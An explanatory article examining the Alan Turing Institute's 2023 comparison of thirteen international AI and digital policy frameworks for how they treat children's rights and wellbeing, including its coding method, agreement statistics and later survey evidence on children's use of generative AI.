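# The Alan Turing Institute's mapping of policy frameworks on AI and children's rights

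## The report, its authors and the children's rights standards behind it

*AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing*, by Mahomed, Aitken and colleagues, compares 13 international policy documents on artificial intelligence and other technologies that depend on data. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published it in November 2023. The researchers measured how much of each document deals with children's rights, with children's wellbeing and with child-centred policy, meaning policy that starts from children's own needs and views. They call the documents "frameworks", a word they use for any text, binding or not, that aims to inform policy.

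Most rules and guidelines for AI concern the technology in general, and hardly anyone had compared what they offer children. When the Turing team piloted guidance from UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, in 2021, UK officials said they had no clear guidance and that the growing number of frameworks made it harder to know what to do.

All 13 documents mention children's rights, but those rights, as defined in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC), take up more than 50% of the content in fewer than half of them. Fewer than half mention or recommend a child rights impact assessment, a structured check of how a policy, product or service affects children's rights.

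### The authors, and Smera Jayadeva

The five authors are Sabeehah Mahomed, Mhairi Aitken, Ayça Atabey, Janis Wong and Morgan Briggs. The work came from the Children's Rights and AI team in the institute's Public Policy Programme, which began in 2018 and helps governments use data-intensive technologies. Aitken leads the institute's research on children and AI, according to her SXSW London speaker profile, *Dr Mhairi Aitken*.

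Smera Jayadeva, a researcher in the same programme, is not one of the report's authors. Her name does not appear on the title page, in the suggested citation or in the acknowledgements, and the Social Science Research Council's catalogue entry lists the same five people. She may still have helped without being credited. She co-wrote *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an introductory workbook for civil servants, with two of the five, Aitken and Briggs, and eight other people.

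Jayadeva gave her views on young people and AI in an interview, *AI and U*. She said that safeguards depend on where a child lives, with many more in the UK and Europe, while the situation is different in the United States or India. She placed the responsibility on guardians, schools and politicians because curious children will explore regardless of what adults do. She warned young people that their data are valuable and could be used against them later, and suggested that they organise with friends at school and approach politicians.

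### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

The UNCRC is the closest thing to a shared minimum standard across those national differences. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1989, and its 54 articles set out the rights of everyone under 18. It binds every state that has ratified it. In November 2023, Mahomed and colleagues counted 196 of 197 states, all but the United States. That exception matters more for AI than for most subjects because many of the companies whose systems children use are American. But the treaty places its duties on governments, and those that have ratified it must protect children on their territory from foreign companies as well as domestic ones.

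No article of the treaty mentions AI, so anyone applying it has to work out what an older right requires of a newer system. The Turing authors picked nine articles for closer analysis. The examples below illustrate how each might apply.

| Article | What the child is entitled to | An example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All the rights in the treaty, without discrimination | A council's model for spotting children at risk learns from records in which poor families are over-represented, and flags their children more often |
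| 3 | Decisions that give the child's best interests priority | An education ministry weighs what pupils would learn from a tutoring system against what the vendor would do with their data |
| 12 | A say in matters that affect the child, and adults who take it seriously | A school consults its pupils before it buys software that tracks their attention |
| 13 | Freedom of expression and access to information | A recommendation system pushes paid political content ahead of what a child was looking for |
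| 19 | Protection from violence, abuse and neglect | A chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm |
| 32 | Protection from economic exploitation | A games company profiles its young players and sells advertisers access to them |
| 34 | Protection from sexual exploitation and abuse | Someone uses an image generator to turn a child's photograph into a sexual image |
| 35 | Protection from abduction, sale and trafficking | A trafficker uses a language model to write convincing job offers to children in several languages |
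| 36 | Protection from other forms of exploitation | A companion app plays on a child's loneliness to keep the child talking |

The authors sorted these into four groups. Article 2 forms the group on non-discrimination and Article 3 the one on best interests, while Articles 12 and 13 together cover children's views and the remaining five cover exploitation. They acknowledge that the articles in the last group overlap. For example, an app whose design is unsuited to a child's age may start as a commercial problem under Articles 32 and 36, then put the child in contact with an adult who means harm, which falls under Articles 34 and 35.

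Mahomed and colleagues describe the selection as a starting point and regard all 54 articles as equally important. The selection includes three of the treaty's four general principles (Articles 2, 3 and 12) but omits the fourth, the right to life, survival and development in Article 6. It also omits Article 16, on privacy, although the authors name privacy and data protection among the subjects for future comparison. A framework could therefore cover children's privacy at length with little effect on its article-by-article results.

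### General comment No. 25

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, a body of independent experts, monitors the treaty's implementation. It publishes "general comments" explaining how it reads the treaty on particular subjects. The Committee adopted its comment on the digital environment on 4 February 2021 (powerlaw.africa, *UN Committee adopts General Comment on children's digital rights*, 2021) and published the text that March. The preparation included a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries.

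In *General comment No. 25* (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child lists artificial intelligence, automated systems and algorithms as parts of the digital environment in which the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies. It adds that digital technology affects the rights of children who never go online. For example, software may help to make a welfare or housing decision about the family of a child who has no phone.

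The Committee warns that automated profiling and decisions can discriminate against children when they rely on biased, partial or unfairly obtained data about them. It wants digital companies to consult children when developing products. It also says that search and recommendation systems should not favour paid content over children's own choices, and that automated systems should not be used to steer children's emotions or behaviour. It is firmest on advertising, where it says states should ban by law the commercial profiling or targeting of children of any age, including when a company has only inferred a child's characteristics.

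The Committee asks states to make impact assessments compulsory for laws, budgets and administrative decisions that concern the digital environment, and to require businesses to carry them out and publish them. In its footnotes, the Committee traces this 2021 request to general comments of 2003 and 2013. Despite that history, most of the documents in the Turing comparison leave these assessments out.

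The treaty binds the states that ratified it, but the comment is the monitoring body's interpretation of the treaty and does not bind them by itself. A state that allows targeted advertising to children has therefore not broken international law simply by departing from the comment. Showing a breach would require arguing that one of the treaty's articles, properly read, requires the ban, and the comment would strongly support that argument. ICTworks' *We Must Act on New Guidance for Children's Rights* (2021) calls general comments "authoritative", the usual word for them. Child Rights Connect, which campaigned for some of the wording, describes this one as the first authoritative international legal text to state explicitly that children's rights apply online as well as offline.

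The 5Rights Foundation, a charity that works on children's digital rights, chaired the steering committee for General comment No. 25 and so has a stake in its success. Its *Five years of General comment No. 25* reports real progress but still calls on leaders to hold technology companies systematically to account.

The comment also predates the general-purpose chatbots that many children now use. The Committee has since joined UNICEF, UNESCO and other bodies in signing the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The statement is dated November 2025, but CADE's *UN bodies issue joint statement on AI and children's rights* gives 19 January 2026 as the day of issue. The signatories accept that the UNCRC does not address AI directly and that, although much of General comment No. 25 is relevant, states need further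 guidance. Some of their recommendations cover matters that the Committee had not addressed in detail in 2021. They ask for built-in safeguards against unhealthy emotional attachment to AI that imitates people, and they count the use of children's data to train AI systems without consent as a form of commercial exploitation. These recommendations, too, create no new legal duties.

### The UNICEF guidance

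UNICEF began its work on AI in 2019 with money and technical support from Finland's foreign ministry. A review of 19 national AI strategies found little about children beyond education, health and privacy. The project's web page, *AI for children*, adds that governments mostly mentioned children as future workers in an AI economy.

UNICEF published the first draft of its *Policy guidance on AI for children* in September 2020. Over 200 people from 39 countries had taken part in expert workshops, and almost 250 children had attended separate workshops in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. Governments, companies and other organisations had already produced more than 160 sets of AI principles. UNICEF said it wanted to complement these, rather than add another set, with child-focused requirements that governments and businesses could apply. Each requirement came with recommendations,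 and UNICEF supplied a roadmap for policymakers and a planning tool for software teams.

Pilots followed in 2021. According to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Policy Guidance on AI for Children piloted* (2021), the Finnish participants were the Helsinki hospital district and a start-up called Someturva. UNICEF launched version 2.0, the edition that the Turing authors assessed, at an online forum on 30 November and 1 December 2021, according to its *Global Forum on AI for Children*. The Turing report is not an outside audit of the UNICEF guidance, because its authors had ties to the project. They ran a pilot and thanked UNICEF's Steven Vosloo, who wrote the first draft with three others, for suggestions on their research. UNICEF also lists Aitken among the project's expert advisers.

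UNICEF's guidance is voluntary. UNICEF "invites and challenges" governments and businesses to use it, and it becomes policy only where a government adopts it. Scotland adopted it as part of its national AI strategy, according to UNICEF's *Growing up in an AI world* (2021). Two years later, Shekhawat and Livingstone of the London School of Economics judged that the guidance was influential across continents, but they still described its adoption as the next step to look forward to.

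The current edition is version 3.0, UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, which an ITU document dates to December 2025. It has ten requirements, up from nine in the earlier editions. The table's right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent in the old list and its position there.

| Version 3.0 (2025) | Nearest requirement in the earlier editions |
|---|---|
| 1. Regulation, oversight and compliance | None |
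| 2. Safety | Safety (5) |
| 3. Data and privacy | Data and privacy (4) |
| 4. Non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination (3) |
| 5. Transparency, explainability and accountability | The same (6) |
| 6. Respect for human and child rights through responsible practice | Knowledge of AI and children's rights for governments and businesses (7) |
| 7. Best interests, development and well-being | Development and well-being (1) |
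| 8. Inclusion | Inclusion (2) |
| 9. Preparation and skills for developments in AI | Preparation for developments in AI (8) |
| 10. An enabling environment | The same (9) |

UNICEF's wording has become more demanding. In 2020 it wanted governments and businesses to know about children's rights, and it now asks them to respect those rights in practice. It also lists regulation and compliance first, though the order may not be a ranking. The requirement on development and well-being now includes "best interests", the term used in Article 3.

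UNICEF attributes the revision to generative AI, children's growing use of AI and changes in how governments regulate it. New material covers AI companions, AI-generated sexual abuse images, armed conflict and cyber operations, and the environmental effects of AI systems. It also covers the AI supply chain, including concerns about child labour and harmful or illegal content in training datasets. UNICEF also says more about how AI can support learning and improve access for children with disabilities. The new edition draws partly on a study of children and caregivers in twelve countries.

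UNICEF's later survey results suggest that the attention to companions was well placed. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) reports that up to half of the children surveyed already use AI, and that one in ten turn to it for advice about things that worry them. In June 2026, after the guidance, UNICEF published *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), a policy brief that compares how six jurisdictions regulate chatbots and companions, and separate recommendations for business. The Turing report's figures for the UNICEF guidance describe the 2021 edition, so they predate all of this material.

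## How the thirteen documents were chosen and measured

Mahomed and colleagues reviewed more than 30 frameworks from around the world and kept 13. Each of the 13 had to be in English, come from a transnational organisation, date from between January 2018 and June 2023, and have a relevant focus. The team excluded journal articles and anything written for a single country. Deciding what was relevant took judgement, and the paper does not list the excluded documents, so readers cannot check how the team applied this criterion.

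| Organisation | Title | Year |
|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | Policy Guidance on AI for Children 2.0 | 2021 |
| UNICEF | The Case for Better Governance of Children's Data | 2021 |
| UNICEF | Towards a Child-Centred Digital Equality Framework | 2022 |
| UNICEF Innocenti | Responsible Innovation in Technology for Children | 2022 |
| UNICEF Innocenti | The Metaverse, Extended Reality and Children | 2023 |
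| United Nations | General comment No. 25 | 2021 |
| United Nations | A Global Digital Compact | 2023 |
| UNESCO | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | 2022 |
| 5Rights Foundation and Western Sydney University | Our Rights in the Digital World | 2021 |
| Council of Europe (a human rights organisation) | Guidelines to respect, protect and fulfil the rights of the child | 2018 |
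| OECD | Companion Document to the OECD Recommendation on Children in the Digital Environment | 2022 |
| World Economic Forum | Artificial Intelligence for Children | 2022 |
| African Union and its expert committee on children's rights (ACERWC) | Day of the African Child 2023 | 2023 |

Five of the 13 documents come from UNICEF or Innocenti, its research office. The authors chose documents by topic rather than publisher, and acknowledge that some organisations appear more often as a result. In any finding about "most frameworks", UNICEF is therefore counted five times.

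Two more of the documents, the 5Rights Foundation's *Our rights in a digital world* and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's General comment No. 25, came out of a single process. *Our rights in a digital world* records 69 workshops held in 2019 to inform the comment, which cites a summary of the workshops. Agreement between the two documents is therefore not independent evidence of a wider consensus.

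The documents also differ in kind. UNESCO's is a formal recommendation to its member states, while one of UNICEF's is a manifesto. ACERWC's *Day of the African Child 2023* (2023) is a 12-page concept note for an annual commemoration of the 1976 student uprising in Soweto. The Turing team included it partly because they saw it as a first step towards regulating these technologies for children across Africa. Eleven of the 13 titles refer to children. The other two, UNESCO's recommendation and the UN's brief on a Global Digital Compact, concern people of all ages, so a low figure for either may reflect its broad subject more than neglect of children.

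### The themes and codes

The team drew its three themes from the UNCRC, its desk research, the wider review of frameworks and its work with children. Each theme has one or more "codes", which are labels researchers attach to passages of text.

| Theme | Code | What the coders marked |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Integration of children's rights | Mentions of children's rights or the UNCRC, but not of human rights in general |
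| Wellbeing | Sociotechnical and wellbeing considerations | Identity, mental health, stages of development, social and economic circumstances |
| Wellbeing | Children's voices and agency | Quotations from children, their participation, their autonomy |
| Wellbeing | Opportunities and benefits | Ways in which technology helps children or lets them exercise their rights |
| Wellbeing | Risks and harms | Any possible adverse effect, physical or psychological |
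| Wellbeing | Digital inclusion and access | Barriers to using technology and measures to reduce them |
| Wellbeing | Disadvantaged and vulnerable children | Groups needing extra care, such as refugees or minorities |
| Recommendations | Child-centred recommendations and policies | Binding or voluntary proposals that specifically mention children |

The rights code contains four narrower codes, one for each group of UNCRC articles the team selected. Anything the coders assigned to a narrower code also counted towards the rights code.

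These definitions overlap, so a proposal to protect refugee children from online sexual exploitation fits the codes for rights, risks, disadvantaged children and recommendations. The percentages for one document therefore need not add up to 100, and a document can score highly on several codes by making one kind of point at length. The rights code is also broad, because the coders marked the phrase "children's rights" and its variants wherever they occurred. A passing reference in a preamble counts just as a detailed duty does, though it takes up less space.

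Some subjects, such as digital literacy and remedies for children who have suffered harm, had no code. The Council of Europe's guidelines discuss both at length, but those passages could raise the guidelines' figures only where they also fit another code.

### From marked passages to percentages

The researchers coded the documents over about four weeks in NVivo, a program for analysing text and other qualitative material. A coder assigns passages to a code, and NVivo calculates how much of the document that code covers. For an ordinary text document, coverage is the percentage of characters assigned to the code, according to *Coding references*, a help page from NVivo's maker, QSR International. PDFs can have a second figure, for the share of the page area assigned to the code. Because NVivo treats white space differently in different file formats, the Turing team first converted all its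 files to the same format.

The team preferred coverage to frequency counts because the documents vary so much in length. Twenty references to children's rights would be a lot in a 12-page concept note but very few in a 100-page report. A count also gives a two-word mention the same weight as a full page of discussion, whereas coverage gives the page more.

Teachers of the software are nonetheless wary of the figure. A glossary from the Australian National University calls it "a curious statistic", and a University of Copenhagen course page, *NVivo and numerical representation*, warns students not to draw statistical conclusions from it. Mahomed and colleagues mostly respect that warning, since they use their percentages to describe 13 documents and run no significance tests. But a cut-off such as "more than 50% coverage", which they use to decide whether a document has a strong focus on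 children's rights, requires a fairly exact number.

### How far the coders agreed

Several of the authors coded the documents, so the results depend on whether they marked the same passages. They agreed on the codes and criteria, completed a first round, and measured how well their choices matched. After discussing the differences, they did a second and a third round and measured again. Overall agreement ended at 86%, and the authors describe their final kappa value, a stricter measure of agreement, as "good" and "strong".

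The procedure is sensible, but it measures agreement among people who had already discussed their disagreements. It shows that the team could apply its own rules consistently. Someone using only the published definitions might mark the documents quite differently, particularly for codes as open to interpretation as "any potential adverse impact".

The 86% is also hard to interpret without the kappa value, which the authors do not report. When neither coder marks a piece of text, percentage agreement counts that as agreement. QSR International's *Coding comparison query* gives the example of a document with 1,000 characters, of which both coders marked 50, only one coder marked 150 and neither marked 800. Their agreement is 85%, almost the same as the Turing team's, even though they agreed on only a quarter of the 200 characters that at least one of them marked.

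Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the 1,000-character example, suppose each coder marked 75 of the 150 disputed characters and 12.5% of the text in total. Coders who marked that much at random would agree about 78% of the time, mostly on what to leave blank, so kappa is only 0.31.

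The same arithmetic gives very different readings of the Turing figure:

| Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 50% | (0.86 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.72 |
| 86% | 80% | (0.86 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.30 |

Two coders would agree by chance on 50% of the text if each marked half of it, and on about 80% if each marked only 11%. At 86% agreement, a broad code could therefore be quite reliable while a narrow one, such as non-discrimination, was not. On the three published scales that QSR International reproduces, a kappa of 0.72 counts as "substantial", "good" or "fair to good". A kappa of 0.30 is "fair" on two of them and "poor" on the third.

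The word "good" gives some indication of the kappa value. On the scale that uses it as a separate grade, "good" starts at 0.61, and with 86% agreement a kappa that high requires chance agreement of no more than about 64%. But the paper does not name the scale it used, and an overall value can conceal weak results for individual codes, which a table of kappa values by code would have shown. NVivo calculates kappa separately for each code in each document, so 12 codes across 13 documents give 156 combinations. Researchers who want one figure have to average these themselves and decide whether longer documents should count for more. QSR International's *Run a Coding Comparison query* describes an older Mac version that supplied an overall kappa automatically.

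### Two heatmaps with two scales

Mahomed and colleagues present the results as two heatmaps, each with a row for every document and a column for every code. The colour of each cell shows which band the coverage falls into. Heatmap 1 covers the eight codes in the table of themes, and Heatmap 2 covers the four narrower codes for groups of UNCRC articles. Both also mark the documents whose authors involved children directly.

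| | Lowest band | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap 1 | 0% | 1–20% | 21–40% | 41–60% | 61–80% | 81–100% |
| Heatmap 2 | 0% | 1% | 2–5% | 6–10% | 11–15% | 15–20% or more |

Different scales for the two heatmaps make sense because a single group of articles will rarely fill a large part of any document, but they mean a reader cannot compare colours across the maps. For example, coverage of 18% falls in the highest band of Heatmap 2 and the second-lowest band of Heatmap 1.

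The heatmap cells contain no printed figures, so readers can see only which percentage band a document falls in. On Heatmap 1, a document that gives 2% of its space to disadvantaged children looks the same as one that gives them 19%. The paper's 50% cut-off for a strong focus on children's rights falls inside the 41–60% band, so the colour alone doesn't show whether a document in that band is above or below it. The team must have had the exact percentages to draw the maps, and publishing them would have solved this.

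### What the percentages leave out

The authors acknowledge that they calculated coverage over each whole document, including white space, references and appendices. Suppose that a 40-page framework devotes 4.8 pages, or 12% of its length, to the best interests of the child. If its publisher adds 20 pages of references that contain nothing on the subject, the same 4.8 pages make up only 8% of the 60-page document. The framework drops from the 11–15% band to the 6–10% band on Heatmap 2, although its treatment of children has not changed. Heatmap 1 would not show the drop, because both figures fall in its 1–20% band.

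At least one document in the sample has long annexes. They take up seven of the 31 pages in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2023) policy brief on the Global Digital Compact, and include lists of UN bodies and documents. If nothing in the annexes fits a code and all the pages hold similar amounts of text, a theme that fills 13% of the other 24 pages would make up only about 10% of the whole document. Coding only the main text of every document would have avoided this problem.

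Even without the annexes, coverage would still measure space, which is a poor guide to what a document calls for. In paragraph 37 of its *Guidelines to respect, protect and fulfil the rights of the child* (2018), the Council of Europe tells member states to outlaw the profiling of children. They may make exceptions only where profiling is in the child's best interests or serves an overriding public interest, and only with legal safeguards. This is one of 124 numbered paragraphs, so it adds very little to any percentage, yet a government that followed it would have to change the way many companies treat children. Several pages of general remarks about the importance of children's rights would score far higher, though they might not change anything.

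Coverage does not measure legal force either. None of the 13 documents is a treaty or a statute. The Council of Europe's guidelines are non-binding, as Northeastern University School of Law's *Council of Europe Moves to Protect Children in the Digital Age* (2018) points out, although they draw partly on conventions that bind states. The rule against country-specific texts excluded the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, which is binding there and which the mapping identifies as an influence on two of the UNICEF documents.

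### Who and what the sample represents

Most of the organisations are headquartered in Europe or North America. The authors worry that experts there may not understand the daily lives of disadvantaged children elsewhere, and they recommend a similar mapping for less developed countries. Searching only in English probably made the imbalance worse. Some of the documents draw on a wider range of children than their publishers' locations suggest. The workshops behind the 5Rights report, for example, gave priority to participants from the global South, although participants were between 9 and 22 years old, so some were adults under the UNCRC's definition.

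The mapping also leaves out international frameworks still in development and those confined to one sector, such as education. It does not present the 13 documents as representative of everything transnational organisations have published on the subject.

The sample is not strictly about AI either, and only three of the titles name it. The authors note that neither the Council of Europe's guidelines nor the ACERWC note mentions AI, and justify including such texts on the grounds that rules about data and digital technology often apply to AI too. This is persuasive for the Council of Europe's guidelines, because their paragraph on profiling covers automated predictions about a child's behaviour, whatever system makes them. The guidelines also advise states to define online offences in technology-neutral terms where possible, so that the law can cover later inventions. The case for the ACERWC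 note is weaker because it deals mainly with internet access, online sexual exploitation and data protection, and its percentages show little about how the ACERWC would want governments to handle an automated decision about a child.

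## What the documents say about children, and what they leave out

### Children's rights

All 13 documents mention children's rights, but fewer than half focus on them strongly. Mahomed and colleagues place UNICEF Innocenti's *Responsible Innovation in Technology for Children* and the 5Rights Foundation's consultation report among those with the strongest focus on rights and wellbeing. Documents with the weakest focus tend to treat children's rights as an abstract consideration or merge them with human rights in general. Merging them leaves out the priority that Article 3 gives to a child's best interests, which has no general equivalent for adults.

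All the documents support protecting children from exploitation, but they differ on what that covers. ACERWC's concept note for the African Union concentrates on online sexual abuse, grooming, harassment and cyberbullying. War, displacement and trafficking make these dangers worse in parts of Africa. The note leaves out economic exploitation, which UNICEF's data manifesto covers in some detail, from the sale of children's personal data to profiling and targeted advertising. The 5Rights report has a chapter on the subject, with many quotations from children. The documents therefore agree on the principle, but less clearly on what a government should forbid.

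Most of the documents warn about discrimination only in general terms, for example by saying that AI may amplify existing bias. The more specific passages mainly concern race, gender and disability. Children in the 5Rights workshops listed more concerns, including poverty, religion, where they live, and bullying that went as far as death threats. They also objected to services that were not available in their first language.

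Most of the documents discuss how governments should regulate others, and few warn governments against infringing children's rights themselves. One exception is ACERWC's note, which cautions African Union member states against "unethical surveillance" and "internet shutdowns". Mahomed and colleagues cite a count by Access Now, a digital rights group, of 187 shutdowns in 35 countries in 2022, 84 of them in India. The omission is serious because governments also run schools, police forces and welfare offices, and may use AI in any of them.

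### Wellbeing

Most of the documents do not define wellbeing or separate it from rights. UNICEF Innocenti does both, describing rights as principles for how people should treat all children and wellbeing as "an individual state that describes how a child is experiencing life". The two are connected, but a child whose rights everyone respects may still fare badly. A school might protect a boy's data, consult him about its software and give him the same access as his classmates, yet he might still be lonely and sleep poorly. Conversely, a girl might enjoy a game whose maker profiles her illegally.

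The distinction between rights and wellbeing affects how anyone would check compliance. An inspector can often judge whether a company respects a right by examining what the company does, but assessing wellbeing requires asking or observing children. If a policy treats the two as the same, a company can answer a complaint about profiling with a survey showing that its users are happy. The Turing team's own codes overlap, which also makes the two somewhat harder to separate.

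Only the OECD's companion document, the Council of Europe's guidelines and the 5Rights report explicitly mention infants and children under two. Many of the others simply refer to everyone under 18. Toddlers cannot read privacy notices or join consultations, so proposals that depend on children doing so apply only to older children.

The UNICEF guidance is the only document to connect the environmental impact of AI with children's wellbeing. It says that AI systems should not harm the environment, particularly through their carbon footprint, and adds that AI could help to address climate change. UNESCO discusses environmental effects without relating them to children. Children may care about these effects more than the documents suggest. The Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025) describes three days of workshops with 40 children aged 9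 to 11 in two Scottish state schools. Environmental damage strongly influenced how they felt about generative AI, and many of their wishes for its future were about reducing that damage.

Mahomed and colleagues also found a strong assumption throughout the documents that dependence on digital technology is inevitable. In its brief on the Global Digital Compact, the UN compares people's reliance on technology to their reliance on natural resources. Hardly any of the documents discuss whether a given technology is needed. The Scottish children, however, preferred arts and crafts to digital tools when both were available, especially for creative work.

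### Participation, and how children feel about technology

About half of the documents had direct input from children, and these tend to give more space to Articles 12 and 13, on children's views and freedom of expression. UNESCO recommends that states involve children but does not report involving them in drafting its own text.

Mahomed and colleagues complain that even the documents with input from children give little information about how the consultations worked and no guidance on running one. The first complaint seems unfair to the 5Rights report, which is a record of workshops. For comparison, the Alan Turing Institute's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2023) describes a project with 87 children aged 7 to 11 in four Scottish schools. The organisers alternated in-person workshops for whole classes with online sessions for a smaller group of "Investigators", an arrangement that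 a ministry could copy.

In the documents, supporting children's agency mostly means giving them suitable information about their rights and data. The Council of Europe also wants children to help shape policies and services. ACERWC calls for children of "varying identities" to take part in decisions, but Mahomed and colleagues found its note mainly protective and paternalistic, with little about children's autonomy. Mahomed and colleagues acknowledge that a first text for a region with very little guidance may have needed to start with risks. In the 5Rights workshops, however, children repeatedly said that adults in authority were too restrictive.

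According to the Alan Turing Institute's mapping, the children whose views feature prominently in the documents were largely enthusiastic about technology, yet almost all the documents concentrate on its risks. But the 5Rights workshops date from 2019 and concerned digital technology in general, so children may not feel the same way about generative AI.

*Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (Hashem, Esnaashari and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 YouGov survey of 780 UK children aged 8 to 12 and their parents. Of the children, 22% had used generative AI, and they were much more positive about it than the rest.

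| | All children | Children who use generative AI | Children who do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find it exciting | 34% | 68% | 24% |
| Do not find it scary or confusing | 32% | 63% | 23% |

Just over half of all the children were neutral or unsure whether generative AI was exciting, and 14% found it scary or confusing, so "largely enthusiastic" fairly describes the users but not children as a whole. The figures also don't show that using the tools makes children keener. Among parents whose children did not use generative AI, 54% said the child had shown no interest in it, so some of the difference between users and non-users probably existed before the users started.

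In the Scottish workshops, a significant number of children became less positive after trying the tools, particularly when the output did not reflect their identity or interests. Children of colour were often frustrated or upset that the image generators did not produce pictures that represented them. The workshops involved only forty children in two schools, so they cannot show how common these reactions are. The survey cannot show this either, because it did not allow comparisons by ethnicity.

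The survey suggests why some children might lose out if policy dealt only with risk. Among users with additional learning needs, 53% said they always used the tools to express things they struggled to communicate alone, compared with 20% of other users. They were also more likely to ask for personal advice (39% against 16%) and to chat for company (37% against 22%). The same figures could support tighter safeguards, since a bad answer could do real damage when a child is seeking company or personal advice. The figures are rough, since only about a fifth of the 170 users, or some 35 children, appear to have had additional learning needs, judging by the percentages for ChatGPT use.

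Evidence from poorer countries is more qualitative. *Children's rights in the age of generative AI* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Atabey, 2025) draws on interviews with children in Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand. The accompanying press release, LSE's *Children and young people across the world call for safer, fairer AI* (2025), does not give the number of children interviewed. Interviews of this kind show what children experience rather than how often. The children valued generative AI for schoolwork, learning languages and getting ideas, and some used it for emotional support. Many also reported wrong answers, biased or harmful content and confusion about how to use it responsibly. Few had any guidance from adults. Most used free versions, which have weaker safeguards and collect a lot of data. The children asked for, among other things, better support for their languages, stronger privacy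 controls and more reliable information about risks. Children had made a similar request about language to 5Rights six years earlier.

Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues later surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries and interviewed 244 teenagers in 15 countries for a larger study, *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI* (2026). In LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026), one of the researchers describes the children as curious and pragmatic and says they want guidance and safeguards rather than bans.

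These studies support only part of the criticism. Children raise many risks themselves, so the documents' attention to risk does not conflict with their views. It also matches parents' views in the UK survey, where 82% were concerned about inappropriate content and 77% about inaccurate information. A stronger criticism is that the documents miss some of the risks children mention, such as environmental damage and poor service in their own language, and say little about what children would lose if protection meant excluding them. However, the later research is not wholly independent of the mapping. The survey and workshops came from the same institute, with funding from the LEGO Group, and Atabey co-wrote both the Turing report and the global South study.

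### What the documents recommend

Six of the 13 documents mention a child rights impact assessment (CRIA):

- General comment No. 25
- the Council of Europe's guidelines
- the UN's brief on a Global Digital Compact
- the OECD's companion document
- the UNICEF guidance
- UNICEF's data manifesto

The count includes any mention, so it groups very different commitments. General comment No. 25 calls for compulsory assessments, while UNICEF's manifesto notes the value of carrying them out alongside data protection assessments. The seven documents that don't mention the assessments include UNESCO's recommendation and the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Children*. The omission is less significant in the 5Rights report, whose main purpose was to record what children said.

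Most of the recommendations are general, which Mahomed and colleagues partly excuse because the documents have to suit many countries. UNESCO, for instance, wants "mechanisms to meaningfully engage children" but doesn't say what they should be. Recommendations to companies are even vaguer about participation, and are often only to consider children's perspectives.

The OECD follows the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code in advising against automated profiling of children unless there is "a compelling reason", such as turning on subtitles for a disabled child. Mahomed and colleagues point out that the same information could expose that child to targeted advertising or higher prices. A more precise rule would therefore also need to limit what the company may do with the profile afterwards.

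Some of the documents call for binding law on accountability, while others don't address accountability at all. ACERWC wants binding regulation that would hold technology companies responsible when they violate children's rights. That would be a large step in a region where 20 of 55 countries had no data protection law or authority when the Turing team wrote. The Council of Europe advises states to require companies to take reasonable and effective steps to enforce their own terms of service, which helps only if the terms are good. UNESCO suggests a liability framework, or at least clearer interpretation of existing ones, and insists that responsibility must always rest with humans, never with an AI system. The World Economic Forum makes the more modest proposal that companies tell users, including children, when a product primarily follows the law of the region where it was developed.

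The documents also agree that countries need to cooperate more, but give very little detail on how or when. UNICEF's data manifesto at least identifies the obstacle as imbalances of power between states, between companies, and between children and those responsible for their rights. It calls for an international approach to children's data.

The UNICEF guidance does relatively well in the comparison. Besides covering the environment and mentioning CRIAs, it is one of two documents that Mahomed and colleagues cite as having more detail on disadvantaged children, and it has a section on girls' participation in AI. It is weaker on involving children in decisions. It recommends consulting parents, teachers, child psychologists and children's rights experts, but children only "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to adults even though Article 12 gives children a say in matters that affect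 them.

### The Turing team's own recommendations

Mahomed and colleagues want policymakers to treat AI's effects on children as an urgent priority and to work with transnational organisations and others to uphold children's rights and wellbeing. They ask for a better balance between benefits and risks, a clearer idea of wellbeing and practical steps towards international cooperation. They also want children to help shape AI systems at every stage, from design to governance, and suggest that a child rights impact assessment (CRIA) may be a practical way to uphold a child's best interests.

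These proposals are about as general as the ones the study criticises. A minister who accepted all of them would still not know which law to change, which systems need a CRIA, who should carry it out, or what should happen if it found a problem. The advice to researchers is more concrete. Besides the mapping of less developed countries, the subjects suggested for future comparison include misinformation and enforcement. This imbalance is understandable in a study designed to compare documents, and a separate paper on the UK covers the practical implications.

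The institute's 2025 briefing was more specific. It recommended guidance or certification schemes to identify AI tools that are safe for classrooms, support pupils' agency and achieve learning outcomes. It also asked developers to involve children and consider the effects on them, even when a product is meant for adults. An outsider could at least check whether a certification scheme exists and which tools have passed.

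### The Oxford review

Wang, Zhao and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Oxford, reviewed AI ethics guidelines in *Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children* (2024) and reached several of the same conclusions. Their article is a "perspective", a form of argued overview, and they did not code passages or calculate coverage as the Turing team did.

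| Subject | Mahomed and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Many documents do not separate age groups, and three mention infants | Guidelines overlook children or treat them as one group |
| Best interests | Some documents explain how to balance different rights | Writers use the term vaguely |
| Impact assessments | Six of 13 mention a CRIA | Very few guidelines stress assessments for systems that children can reach |
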